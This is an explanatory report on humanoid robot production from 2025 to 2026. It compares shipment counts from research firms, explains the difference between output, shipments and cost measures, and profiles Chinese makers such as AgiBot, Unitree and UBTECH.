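# Humanoid and general-purpose robots in the 2020s: production volumes, unit costs and the existing stock

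## What counts as a robot, a shipment and a cost

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and legs, though some counts include robots with wheels instead of legs. A general-purpose robot would switch between tasks in places built for people, whereas a robot arm on a car assembly line usually does one task for years in a space engineers designed around it. For decades, universities and large companies built humanoids one at a time or in small batches. In the mid-2020s, manufacturers, most of them Chinese, began to sell them by the thousand, and investors put billions of dollars into efforts to build general-purpose robots.

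Published counts of humanoid robots differ widely. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counted about 7,000 sold worldwide in 2025, according to Reuters (*Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that makers built roughly 16,000 that year. The Chinese company Unitree alone reported shipping more than 5,500. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which machines qualify as humanoid and whether the count covers robots sold, built or delivered.

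### Types of robot

The IFR bases its statistics on a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021), which defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some autonomy that travels, handles objects or positions them. An arm that a person controls remotely the whole time is a "robotic device", so it doesn't count as a robot. The autonomy requirement matters for humanoids because many still need a human operator for part of their work.

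The table gives the main types, with one commercial model of each.

| Type | Build | Example | Output in 2025, as Denain and Rivière estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | Two arms, a torso and a head, on legs or wheels | Unitree G1 | about 16,000 |
| Mobile manipulator | One or more arms on a base that can move around | Boston Dynamics Stretch, which unloads boxes from trucks | no separate estimate |
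| Quadruped | Four legs, usually without an arm | Boston Dynamics Spot | about 81,000 |
| Fixed industrial arm | A jointed arm bolted in place, programmable in at least three axes | KUKA KR Quantec | about 570,000 |
| Wheeled robot | A wheeled base without an arm | iRobot Roomba, a vacuum cleaner | about 33 million |

Robot vacuum cleaners make up most of the last row. Wheeled robots for professional use are far rarer. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025.

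The borders between these types are blurred, and the hardest machine to classify is one with a head, a torso and two arms on a wheeled base. A draft of the ISO vocabulary (ISO, 2025) defines a humanoid as looking and moving like a human, and includes travel on lower limbs in "moving", which, read literally, rules out wheels. The IFR requires a human-like appearance and autonomous operation in surroundings designed for people, but not legs. Unitree sells two-armed robots on wheels but leaves them out of its humanoid figures. The same machine can therefore be counted as a humanoid in one tally and a mobile manipulator in another.

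A mobile manipulator is a robot arm mounted on a self-driving base. The IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*), so adding its industrial and service totals counts the machine twice. The IFR has begun to ask suppliers how many mobile manipulators they sell, but its headline totals still count the arm and base separately.

Some counts also set a minimum height. The IFR's 7,000 covers only humanoids above 140 cm, which it calls full-size. That excludes Unitree's mass-market model, the G1, which is about 130 cm tall. This exclusion probably explains much of the gap between the IFR's world total and the estimate of 16,000. UBTECH, a Shenzhen maker, sets the minimum at 160 cm and also excludes toys and remote-controlled machines. By that definition, it sold 1,079 humanoids in 2025 and ranked first in the world, according to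 the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). Unitree shipped about five times as many humanoids that year under its own definition.

Purpose is the least settled criterion. The IFR excludes consumer and military humanoids from its tally and describes the 7,000 as intended for commercial and professional work beyond research and entertainment. But its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of them went to research institutions, or to companies that use them to record training data for AI models. The federation may have classified the robots by their makers' intentions rather than by what buyers did with them. It also draws its service-robot figures from a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true number of full-size humanoids could well be higher.

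### Orders, capacity, output, shipments and robots in use

Robot makers and journalists measure how many robots a company "makes" by five quantities. Orders are robots that customers have asked for, under either binding contracts or loose agreements that run for several years. Capacity is the number of robots a factory could build in a year at full rate. Units built are robots that came off the line. Shipments are robots sent to customers. Units in use are robots that somebody is running.

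A hypothetical manufacturer shows how much these figures can differ. At the start of a year, its customers have 400 working robots. Its new factory has the capacity to build 5,000 robots a year, and customers order 3,000. Parts arrive late, so the company builds only 1,200. It ships 900 of these, keeps 100 in its laboratory for testing and has 200 in a warehouse on 31 December. Customers have received 1,300 robots in all, of which 350 have broken down for good and 250 are still in crates. That leaves 700 running at customers' sites, plus the 100 in the laboratory.

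| Quantity | Invented maker, one year |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 5,000 |
| Orders | 3,000 |
| Units built | 1,200 |
| Units shipped | 900 |
| Units in use at year-end | 800 |

The company could truthfully put any of these numbers in a press release. A sixth quantity, the stock, is the number of usable robots that exist on a given date, whether or not anyone is running them. Here it is 1,250, made up of the 800 in use, the 250 in crates and the 200 in the warehouse.

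Real makers show similar gaps. Agility Robotics, an American company, set a target of 10,000 humanoids a year for its RoboFab plant, but Denain and Rivière put the plant's actual output at around 150 to 500, at most 5% of the target. Unitree, the best-known maker in the field, reported that in 2025 it built more than 6,500 humanoids and delivered more than 5,500 to end customers, and said its orders exceeded deliveries. It published the figures because unofficial ones were circulating. The research firm Omdia had estimated the company's shipments at around 4,200 (Shen, *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*), almost a quarter below the deliveries Unitree reported. The IFR cannot settle such differences because it keeps each company's data confidential.

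Shipments don't always match installations. The IFR would prefer to count robots installed at the customer's site, but it accepts shipment data because that is often all a supplier has. Müller describes two resulting errors. A reseller may export a robot without the maker's knowledge, so it is counted in the wrong country, and a robot shipped in December may not start work until the next year. Shipments can also differ from sales, because a maker that rents out its robots ships them without selling them. For service robots, the IFR counts both units sold and rental fleets.

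In most countries, nobody counts the stock of robots directly. For industrial robots, the IFR adds up the last 12 years of installations, assuming that each robot works for 12 years and is then immediately retired. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that 15 years might be more accurate, while Müller expects cheap recent models to last less than five. The resulting estimate in IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* is 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, about eight times the roughly 600,000 that factories installed that year.

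Applying a 12-year life to humanoids would keep almost every one shipped in the 2020s in the stock, including prototypes that broke within months. Cumulative production also counts robots that no longer work. Unitree announced on 12 August 2026 that it had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026). The number still working on that date was lower by however many had broken or been scrapped.

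### Five meanings of cost

"Cost" can mean at least five things. The bill of materials is the total cost of the parts in one robot, including motors, gears, battery, sensors, computer and frame. Outside analysts often estimate it by listing the parts and pricing each one. It leaves out assembly, overheads, research and profit. Manufacturing cost adds factory expenses such as assembly labour, testing, spoiled parts and a share of the building and machinery. The list price is the price the maker advertises. The average selling price is revenue from the product divided by units sold, so it reflects discounts and the mix of cheap and expensive versions. Cost per hour worked is the user's total spending over the robot's life divided by its hours of useful work.

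Suppose the invented maker spends $30,000 on parts for each robot and another $10,000 in the factory, for a manufacturing cost of $40,000. It advertises the robot at $80,000, but discounts for large customers bring the average selling price down to $64,000. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, is then 24,000 / 64,000, or 37.5%. On 900 robots that leaves $21.6 million for research, sales staff and offices. A young robotics company can easily spend more than that, so it can report a large loss despite a healthy gross margin.

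The calculation is different for the buyer. Suppose a warehouse buys a robot for $64,000, spends $8,000 a year on repairs and electricity, and scraps it after three years, for a total of $88,000. If the robot does 4,000 hours of useful work a year, each hour costs about $7. If it does only 1,000 hours because it is often charging or waiting for a technician, each hour costs about $29. A remote operator who earns $20 an hour and watches four robots adds $5 to either figure. A robot that works half as fast as a person also needs two hours to do what a person does in one. Estimates that robots will undercut human wages therefore depend at least as much on assumed hours, lifetime and speed as on the purchase price.

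Company accounts allow one of these figures, the average selling price, to be calculated. UBTECH's 1,079 full-size humanoids brought in 820 million yuan in 2025, or about 760,000 yuan ($109,000) each. That revenue may also include software, installation or training, in which case the robots alone sold for less. The average price also gives a rough robot count for orders stated only in money. In November 2025 UBTECH (2025) announced more than 800 million yuan of humanoid orders and a target of 500 deliveries for the year. At the 2025 average price, those orders would come to about 1,050 robots, roughly twice the delivery target.

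### Doubling time and the starting stock

Because production is growing fast from a low base, analysts often describe it by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. If a quantity grows by some factor over a period *t*, the doubling time *T* is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a maker whose yearly output rises from 1,000 robots to 3,000 over 24 months. The growth factor is 3, and T = 24 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 15 months.

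Doubling times can differ between the stock of robots and yearly output. If a factory builds 1,000 robots every year, the stock it has created doubles during its second year even though its output never grows. The difference is smaller for industrial robots. By the IFR's count, their stock grew by 9% in 2025 and yearly installations by 11%, rates that imply doubling times of about 8 years for the stock and 6.6 years for installations. For humanoids, Denain and Rivière calculate that output doubled every 6 months between 2022 and 2025. They warn against relying on that pace because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

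The size of the stock would matter most if robots could one day build more robots, along with the factories and parts needed to make them. The stock would then compound. With a starting stock N₀ and a doubling time T, it would reach N₀ × 2^(t/T) after a time t. A starting stock ten times larger would reach any given size 3.3 doublings sooner, which is more than three years if each doubling takes a year (estimates of the doubling time vary a good deal). The relevant stock would also include much more than humanoids. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that a single robot probably could not copy itself, and that machines in many factories would have to reproduce themselves as a group. No group of machines can do this today. Robot arms already help to manufacture other robots, but people still do much of the physical work in factories and direct all of it. Carmakers,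 among the first industrial customers for humanoids, were still running pilots in September 2026 with a few robots, or at most a few dozen, in their plants, according to Bieller.

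## How many humanoid robots have been shipped

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them between July and September. This is the newest worldwide count, made by the market research firm Counterpoint Research and reported on 4 December in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Totals from other firms and industry bodies for 2025 and the first half of 2026 differ widely. For January to June 2026, the lowest worldwide total is 19,100, while one Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 for China alone.

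Estimates for 2025 lie closer together, apart from the IFR's 7,000, which covers only tall models. TechNode reported Omdia's count as about 13,000, and CGTN (2026) reported about 18,000 from another market research firm, the International Data Corporation (IDC). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) matches the estimate by Denain and Rivière. Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* puts combined shipments at nearly 53,000, of which 31%, or about 16,400, were humanoids. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) cites a March 2026 industry report that counted only Chinese shipments. It put them at about 14,400, or 84.7% of the world total, which implies about 17,000 worldwide.

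Counterpoint Research (2026) published a total for shipments in the first half of 2026. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports Smart Analytics Global's total for the same period, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) summarises IDC's. The two highest figures come from Chinese industry bodies. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one from the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance. The other is from a report by the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, described in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

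| Period | Counter | Humanoid robots | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IFR | about 7,000 | Sales of models above 140 cm, without consumer or military robots |
| 2025 | Omdia | about 13,000 | Shipments |
| 2025 | Industry report of March 2026 | about 14,400 | Shipments from China only, method undisclosed |
| 2025 | Denain and Rivière | about 16,000 | Robots produced |
| 2025 | Counterpoint Research | about 16,000 | Robots installed |
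| 2025 | Smart Analytics Global | about 16,400 | Shipments, calculated from the 31% share |
| 2025 | IDC | about 18,000 | Shipments, including small and wheeled models |
| January to June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | Shipments, including small and wheeled models |
| January to June 2026 | Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | Shipments, including small and wheeled models |
| January to June 2026 | IDC | nearly 25,000 | Shipments, including small models for consumers |
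| January to June 2026 | Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 | Shipments by Chinese makers only |
| January to June 2026 | Committee of 100 | over 40,000 | Shipments from China only, method undisclosed |
| July to September 2026 | Counterpoint Research | over 16,000 | Shipments |

### The dispute over Unitree's shipments in 2025

Omdia, Counterpoint and IDC all ranked AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, first in the world for humanoid shipments in 2025. Omdia's report, which AgiBot cited on 9 January 2026, credited the company with 5,168 humanoids, or 39% of the total, followed by Unitree with 4,200 and UBTECH with 1,000. Counterpoint published the same order a few days later, with shares of nearly 32% for AgiBot and 27% for Unitree, or about 5,100 and 4,300 robots. On 22 January IDC put AgiBot's shipments at about 5,200.

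Unitree responded the same day with its own figure of more than 5,500, which would put it ahead of AgiBot. The figure excludes unfilled orders and other types of robot, according to Caixin's *Unitree Defends Robot Sales as Rival Claims Market Crown* (2026). Using it in Omdia's count would raise the world total from 13,000 to about 14,300 and lower AgiBot's share from 39% to 36%.

Unitree's prospectus, which it published before listing its shares, supports the claim about shipments. Liao reports that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. Sales were lower than shipments partly because some customers had not formally accepted their robots by the end of the year. However, the prospectus's production figure is almost 800 below the 6,500 that Unitree claimed in January, and the reason is unknown.

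Omdia seems to have since revised its estimate. In June, Fortune (2026) cited Omdia figures of more than 5,000 each for AgiBot and Unitree, though the world total was still "more than 13,000". It is unclear how Omdia first arrived at 4,200. Counterpoint's similar result suggests that the two firms may have used the same information. Smart Analytics Global ranks Unitree first, with 34% of the humanoids shipped in 2025, or about 5,600. Counting only legged robots would probably widen Unitree's lead, because AgiBot's total includes wheeled humanoids and Unitree's does not.

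### Why the counts differ

All three research firms include wheeled models in their counts for the first half of 2026, so those models explain little of the disagreement between them. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) lists wheeled humanoids as a separate category. Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global both count AgiBot's G series, which Humanoid.guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs* describes as wheeled.

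Size has a much larger effect. Of the 5,200 humanoids that IDC credited to AgiBot in 2025, only 1,300 were full-size, so counting only full-size machines would exclude three-quarters of the company's shipments. The minimum size also matters, because some makers now sell small humanoids to households, such as the Bumi, which the Chinese company Noetix prices below $1,600. If one research firm counts these machines as humanoids and another treats them as toys, the gap between their totals could widen quickly as sales grow.

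That may already have happened. The table below splits the three counts for the first half of 2026 into AgiBot, Unitree and everyone else. The "other makers" column is the total minus the two leaders' counts, so it is approximate.

| Counter | AgiBot | Unitree | Other makers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 | 22,000 |
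| IDC, as Koetsier reports it | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 | 25,000 |

IDC has the highest total but the lowest figure for Unitree. Its total is higher only because it counts more than twice as many robots from smaller makers as either of the other firms does. Cheap consumer models could explain the difference. According to ifeng's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), IDC found that makers had begun shipping small, low-cost humanoids to private buyers in China, partly through online shops. It is unclear whether the other two firms exclude these machines.

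Counterpoint's shipment counts are roughly 10% to 20% higher than Smart Analytics Global's for AgiBot, for Unitree and for the rest. As Forbes pointed out, both firms rank the same five makers in the same order and give Unitree 31% of the market. A disagreement over whether to count one type of robot would probably affect some makers more than others, since Unitree sells mostly one small legged model and AgiBot has a wider range. The firms may instead use different rules for when a robot counts as shipped, or make different guesses where makers publish nothing.

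A rough check supports Counterpoint's figure for Unitree over IDC's. Unitree had built roughly 18,000 two-legged humanoids by 12 August 2026, including between 5,700 and 6,500 in 2025. IDC's reported growth of 508% in 2025 implies that about 3,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in 2024. Even if Unitree had made all of them, it would still have built some 8,500 robots between January and mid-August 2026. At a constant rate, it would have built nearly 7,000 by the end of June, close to Counterpoint's figure. IDC's figure of 5,000 would fit only if Unitree had built up a large unsold stock or raised its output sharply in the summer.

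Robots that stay with their makers are another source of disagreement. Counterpoint attributed nearly 5% of humanoid installations in 2025 to Tesla, or close to 800 robots, while Omdia put the company's total at a few hundred at most. Installations, unlike shipments, can include robots that a company uses in its own buildings. This could explain the difference, but Counterpoint does not say where Tesla's robots were. It also does not distinguish consistently between the two terms. In August it described a forecast of more than 50,000 shipments in 2026 as growth of 210%, which makes sense only if it treats the 16,000 installations of 2025 as shipments.

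Some figures seem to conflict because sources confuse where robots are made with where they are sold. By IDC's count, Chinese makers shipped nearly 24,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, including exports, or about 95% of the world total. Chinese customers received more than 19,000, or 77.9%. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) presents those 19,000 as the robots that China shipped.

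None of this explains the totals from the Chinese industry bodies. The Committee of 100 says that China's 40,000 robots were 97% of the world's, which implies a world total of about 41,000. If AgiBot and Unitree shipped as many as Counterpoint estimates, other Chinese makers must have shipped more than 23,000. That is over four times Counterpoint's figure for all other makers and twice IDC's. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) counts more than 140 humanoid manufacturers in China, so the others would have had to ship about 170 robots each on average. But Counterpoint estimates that the third-largest maker, Galbot, shipped just over 1,100 and the fifth-largest, Leju Robotics, shipped 650, so it is hard to believe that still smaller companies shipped so many.

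The Committee may have included toys, orders or robots that makers kept, but it has not disclosed its method. Its 97% share is almost the same as the one Smart Analytics Global published nine days earlier for a world total less than half as large, so the Committee may have combined a share from one count with a volume from another. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* repeats the figure of 40,000, but Xinhua, the state news agency, used 19,100 for the world a week after the Committee's report. The Alliance's 30,000 is closer to IDC's total but has no breakdown by maker. A range of 19,000 to 25,000 for the first half of 2026 rests on better evidence until the Committee or the Alliance publishes a breakdown by maker.

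### Growth rates

Growth rates depend on the counter too. Smart Analytics Global's total rose from 5,100 in the first half of 2025 to 19,100 a year later, as TechNode reported. The growth factor is 3.75, so the doubling time is

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln 3.75 ≈ 6.3 months

IDC reports that shipments rose 432%, to 5.32 times their earlier level, which implies a doubling time of about 5 months. Counterpoint reports a rise of "nearly 300%", almost a fourfold increase, which implies a doubling time of just over 6 months.

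These are averages over a full year, but the same sources can also be used to compare consecutive half-years. IDC's growth rate implies about 4,700 shipments in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 13,300 of the year's 18,000 for the second half. In the first half of 2026 there were 25,000, or 1.88 times as many, so the doubling time had lengthened to 6.6 months. The table gives the same calculation for the other two firms.

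| Counter | Doubling time, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Doubling time, second half of 2025 to first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 6.3 months | 7.9 months |
| IDC | 5.0 months | 6.6 months |
| Counterpoint Research | just over 6 months | 5.6 months |

Two of the three counts show growth slowing by early 2026. In Counterpoint's count, growth slowed later. By that count, makers shipped an average of 11,000 humanoids a quarter in the first half of the year and 16,000 in the third quarter, a doubling time of about 8 months. All of these short-run figures are rough, because the totals are rounded and a few large deliveries can change a quarter's result.

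A handful of companies can also change the yearly rate sharply because the market started so small. Smart Analytics Global reports that AgiBot's shipments rose by 562% between the two first halves, from about 1,300 to 8,400. AgiBot alone supplied about half of the world's increase of 14,000 robots. One company's success with a few new models is weak evidence of whether the industry can keep doubling once it ships hundreds of thousands of robots a year.

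Extrapolation also magnifies small differences. If shipments kept doubling every 6.3 months from Smart Analytics Global's 19,100, they would reach about 3.8 million in the first half of 2030. Starting from IDC's 25,000 and doubling every 5 months gives about 19 million, five times as many, although the two totals for 2026 differ by less than a third. Denain and Rivière extended their own six-month doubling time to 2031 and got about 75 million humanoids a year, which they consider highly speculative.

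Research firms expect growth to slow a great deal. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies a doubling time of almost 16 months. IDC raised its forecast for 2030 from 510,000 in April 2026 to more than 750,000 in September, which still implies an average doubling time of about 11 months from 2025 onwards. Growth will depend heavily on new kinds of buyer, because research and education, performances and government data centres still accounted for 69% of shipments in IDC's count for the first half of 2026, and those customers are unlikely to need millions of robots.

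### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasters have so far underestimated shipments. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (July 2024) predicted 38,000 shipments in 2030. Makers shipped more than 10,000 robots in 2025, two years earlier than forecast, by Omdia's count, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, by Counterpoint's.

Early forecasts for 2026 were also low. In April, TrendForce forecast that Chinese output would grow by as much as 94% (*China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*, 2026). The March industry report put China's 2025 shipments at 14,400 humanoids, and 94% growth would raise that to about 28,000. The investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast the same number for China, and Fortune was still citing it on 6 June.

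Around the end of June, Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China to 50,000 humanoids, according to Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. IDC later counted more than 19,000 humanoids delivered to Chinese customers in the first half of the year, so deliveries would have had to fall by more than half in the second to match the earlier forecast of 28,000.

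In August, Counterpoint forecast that more than 50,000 humanoid robots would ship worldwide in 2026, and Smart Analytics Global forecast nearly 60,000. To reach 50,000, manufacturers need to ship another 12,000 in the fourth quarter, 25% fewer than in the third. The year's total will be about 54,000 if fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, or about 59,000 if shipments keep doubling every 8 months.

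Smart Analytics Global's forecast looks harder to reach by the firm's own count. Its total for the first half was about 13% below Counterpoint's, and a similar gap in the third quarter would put its nine-month total near 33,000. To meet the forecast, makers would then have to ship about 27,000 humanoids between October and December, almost twice as many as in the previous three months.

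## Production by Chinese makers

Two Chinese companies have built about two-thirds of the world's humanoid robots. AgiBot had made 20,000 by September 2026, and Unitree about 18,000 by mid-August. Makers worldwide had shipped an estimated 57,000 by the end of September, based on Counterpoint's totals for 2025 and 2026 plus the roughly 3,000 that IDC's growth rate implies for 2024. Most of the other Chinese makers build far fewer, and several have announced targets many times their output.

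### AgiBot

Peng Zhihui, a former Huawei engineer, co-founded AgiBot in Shanghai in 2023. The company announced its 5,000th robot in December 2025 and its 10,000th in March 2026. The total reached 20,000 in September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Output seems to have stayed near 1,700 robots a month since the end of 2025, though the announcements are too far apart to rule out a modest rise.

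At that pace AgiBot would have built about 15,000 robots by the end of June, 10,000 of them since its December announcement. That fits the research firms' estimates of 8,400 to 9,700 shipments in the first half of 2026. Omdia's figure of 5,168 shipments for 2025 is harder to reconcile with the announcement. If AgiBot had built only 5,000 robots in total by December, then to match Omdia's figure it must have built several hundred more before New Year and shipped nearly all the robots it had ever made during 2025.

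AgiBot's revenue is consistent with the growth in its shipments. It took in 1.05 billion yuan in 2025 and nearly 2 billion in the first half of 2026. Dividing the 2025 revenue by Omdia's shipment figure and the 2026 revenue by Counterpoint's gives about 200,000 yuan per robot in both periods. The company's range includes full-size, half-size and wheeled models (China Daily, *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend*, 2026), and it is unknown how many of the 20,000 robots have legs.

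### Unitree

Unitree, founded in Hangzhou in 2016, sold four-legged robots for years before it launched its first humanoid, the H1, in August 2023. Its May 2026 prospectus (宇树科技, *招股说明书*) gives separate figures for humanoids built, shipped and sold.

| Year | Built | Shipped | Sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 2024 | 545 | 537 | 412 |
| 2025 | 5,716 | 5,511 | 5,215 |
| Total | 6,270 | 6,057 | 5,632 |

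Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* (2026), written two months earlier, gives 410 sales for 2024. Subtracting those and the five sales in 2023 from the three-year total would leave 5,217 for 2025, two more than Unitree now reports.

In 2025, Unitree shipped 296 more humanoids than it sold, mainly because some customers had yet to accept their robots. The number awaiting acceptance at the end of the year was probably larger than 296, since the 2025 sales include some robots shipped in 2024. Over three years, shipments exceeded sales by 425. Unitree had also built 213 humanoids that it had not shipped and may have been storing or using itself.

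In January 2026, Unitree described all 5,500 shipments as sold, although several hundred did not yet count as sales. Distributors brought in 38% of the company's revenue in 2025, so some of the shipped robots may also have been with dealers.

Unitree's output rose sharply in 2026. Its cumulative total of 18,000 on 12 August implies that it had built about 11,700 humanoids since 1 January, or nearly 1,600 a month, compared with fewer than 500 a month in 2025. The higher production figure that Unitree gave in January for 2025 would reduce the 2026 output to about 10,900. At a constant rate, Unitree would have built 8,800 to 9,500 by the end of June, more than even Counterpoint's estimate of 7,000 shipments. Either undelivered robots piled up or output rose during the summer.

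Two news reports overstate how fast Unitree's production rose. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026) presents the 18,000 robots as deliveries in the first seven months of 2026, although the figure covers production since 2023. 凤凰网科技's *宇树科技人形机器人累计下线约18000台，2026上半年全球市占率31%* (2026) subtracts 11,000 robots of one model, the G1, from a total for all two-legged models to get an increase of 7,000 between May and August, so the real increase must have been smaller.

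Unitree wants to build a factory that can make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year. Gasgoo reports that construction should take two years. The plant could make about four times as many humanoids a year as the company was building in mid-2026. Unitree's existing workshops have no fixed design capacity, because managers move workers between production lines as orders change.

### UBTECH

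UBTECH's output has fallen far behind its target. The company sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, and that December it projected an annual output of 10,000 for 2026, according to Caixin. It sold 921 in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). To reach 10,000 sales, it would have to sell almost ten times as many in the second half.

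UBTECH reported those 921 sales as a rise of 1,947% on a year earlier, which implies that it sold only 45 robots in the first half of 2025 and therefore about 1,034 in the second. Sales then fell by about 11% in the first half of 2026. Many customers may take delivery near the end of the year, in which case sales will be higher in the second half of 2026.

On 12 September 2026 UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, in the southern region of Guangxi, with a stated capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH lance une usine de 10 000 robots humanoïdes* (2026) gives its intended pace as one robot every ten minutes. At that rate, a single eight-hour shift could build 10,000 in about 210 working days. UBTECH has therefore reached its target of 10,000 if the target refers to capacity, but even at full rate from its opening day the plant would make only about 3,000 robots by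 the end of 2026. It will mainly build the Walker S, which has legs, and the Cruzr series, which includes wheeled models.

UBTECH also reports selling 16,123 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of 2026, which would make it the world's largest maker. About 15,200 of these were not full-size, and were presumably the small humanoids it has long sold for education and entertainment. Counterpoint seems to exclude these smaller robots, since it ranks Galbot third in the world with about 1,100 shipments. Adding them to Counterpoint's world total of 22,000 gives about 37,000, close to the 40,000 that the Committee of 100 claims for China. They may therefore explain much of the difference between the Committee's figure and Counterpoint's.

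Orders for the U1, UBTECH's first full-size consumer humanoid, far exceed the company's sales of full-size humanoids. UBTECH had more than 11,000 orders before the first deliveries, according to TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026), and the total later passed 13,361. It is unclear how many buyers can still cancel. A joint venture with the supply-chain and property company C&D has a slower timetable, aiming to sell at least 10,000 humanoids by 2030, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

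### Smaller makers

Most other makers still build robots in the hundreds. The table combines Counterpoint's estimates for the first half of 2026 with company figures from Caixin and Unitree's prospectus.

| Maker | Base | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
| Galbot | Wheels | About 1,100 shipped, January to June 2026 |
| Leju | Mostly legs | 910 sold in 2023–2025, of which 609 full-size; 650 shipped, January to June 2026 |
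| Booster Robotics | Legs | Almost 1,000 shipped by late 2025 |
| EngineAI, Fourier and XPeng | Legs | Probably fewer than 650 each, January to June 2026 |
| Deep Robotics | Legs | 4 sold in 2023–2025 |

The estimate for EngineAI, Fourier and XPeng is based on Counterpoint's ranking. Leju ranked fifth, so every company outside the top five should have shipped fewer robots than Leju.

Galbot's main product has two arms and a torso on a wheeled base, so it would be classed as a mobile manipulator in some counts. AgiBot, UBTECH and Unitree also sell wheeled models. In December 2025 Galbot announced a partnership with the manufacturer Zhejiang Baida Seiko covering more than 1,000 robots, roughly as many as Galbot shipped in the next six months.

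XPeng, an electric-car maker, announced in November 2025 that it would begin mass production of its Iron humanoid by the end of 2026. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, had about 1,000 orders in June 2026 and expected to be able to deliver 5,000 robots within the year. It had built only a few hundred (Chan, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*).

### How output rose so quickly

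Unitree could expand humanoid production quickly partly because it already made quadrupeds in large numbers. Its humanoids and quadrupeds share designs for joint drives, mechanical structures and battery management, as well as software. The company built 7,240 quadrupeds in 2024 and 26,032 in 2025, so it had experience making motors and gearboxes in volume before it sold humanoids by the thousand. Experience with quadrupeds does not guarantee success with humanoids, however. Deep Robotics sold 4,195 quadrupeds and wheel-legged robots between 2023 and 2025, but only four humanoids.

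Assembling tens of thousands of robots a year requires little machinery. Unitree built almost 32,000 robots of all kinds in 2025, and at the end of that year its machines had an original cost of 13.1 million yuan, or about $1.9 million. It had 516 employees, including 184 in research, and rented all its buildings. Contractors did some of the work, including mounting electronic components on circuit boards, moulding plastic and winding motors. A company that assembles robots largely by hand can hire workers and rent more space much faster than it can equip an automated factory.

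The same approach may limit production at higher volumes. Shang Yangxing, chief executive of BridgeDP Robotics, told Caixin that leading makers have basic assembly lines but that further automation costs too much while volumes are small and designs keep changing.

Nearby suppliers also helped. Unitree spent 794 million yuan on materials in 2025, about four times as much as in 2024. Its five largest suppliers accounted for less than a quarter of that spending, and it reported no shortages. Those it named for 2024 and 2025 include companies in Shanghai, Ningbo and other parts of Zhejiang, Unitree's home province. When a design changes, engineers can visit such suppliers and have new parts within days, which is useful while products are still changing often.

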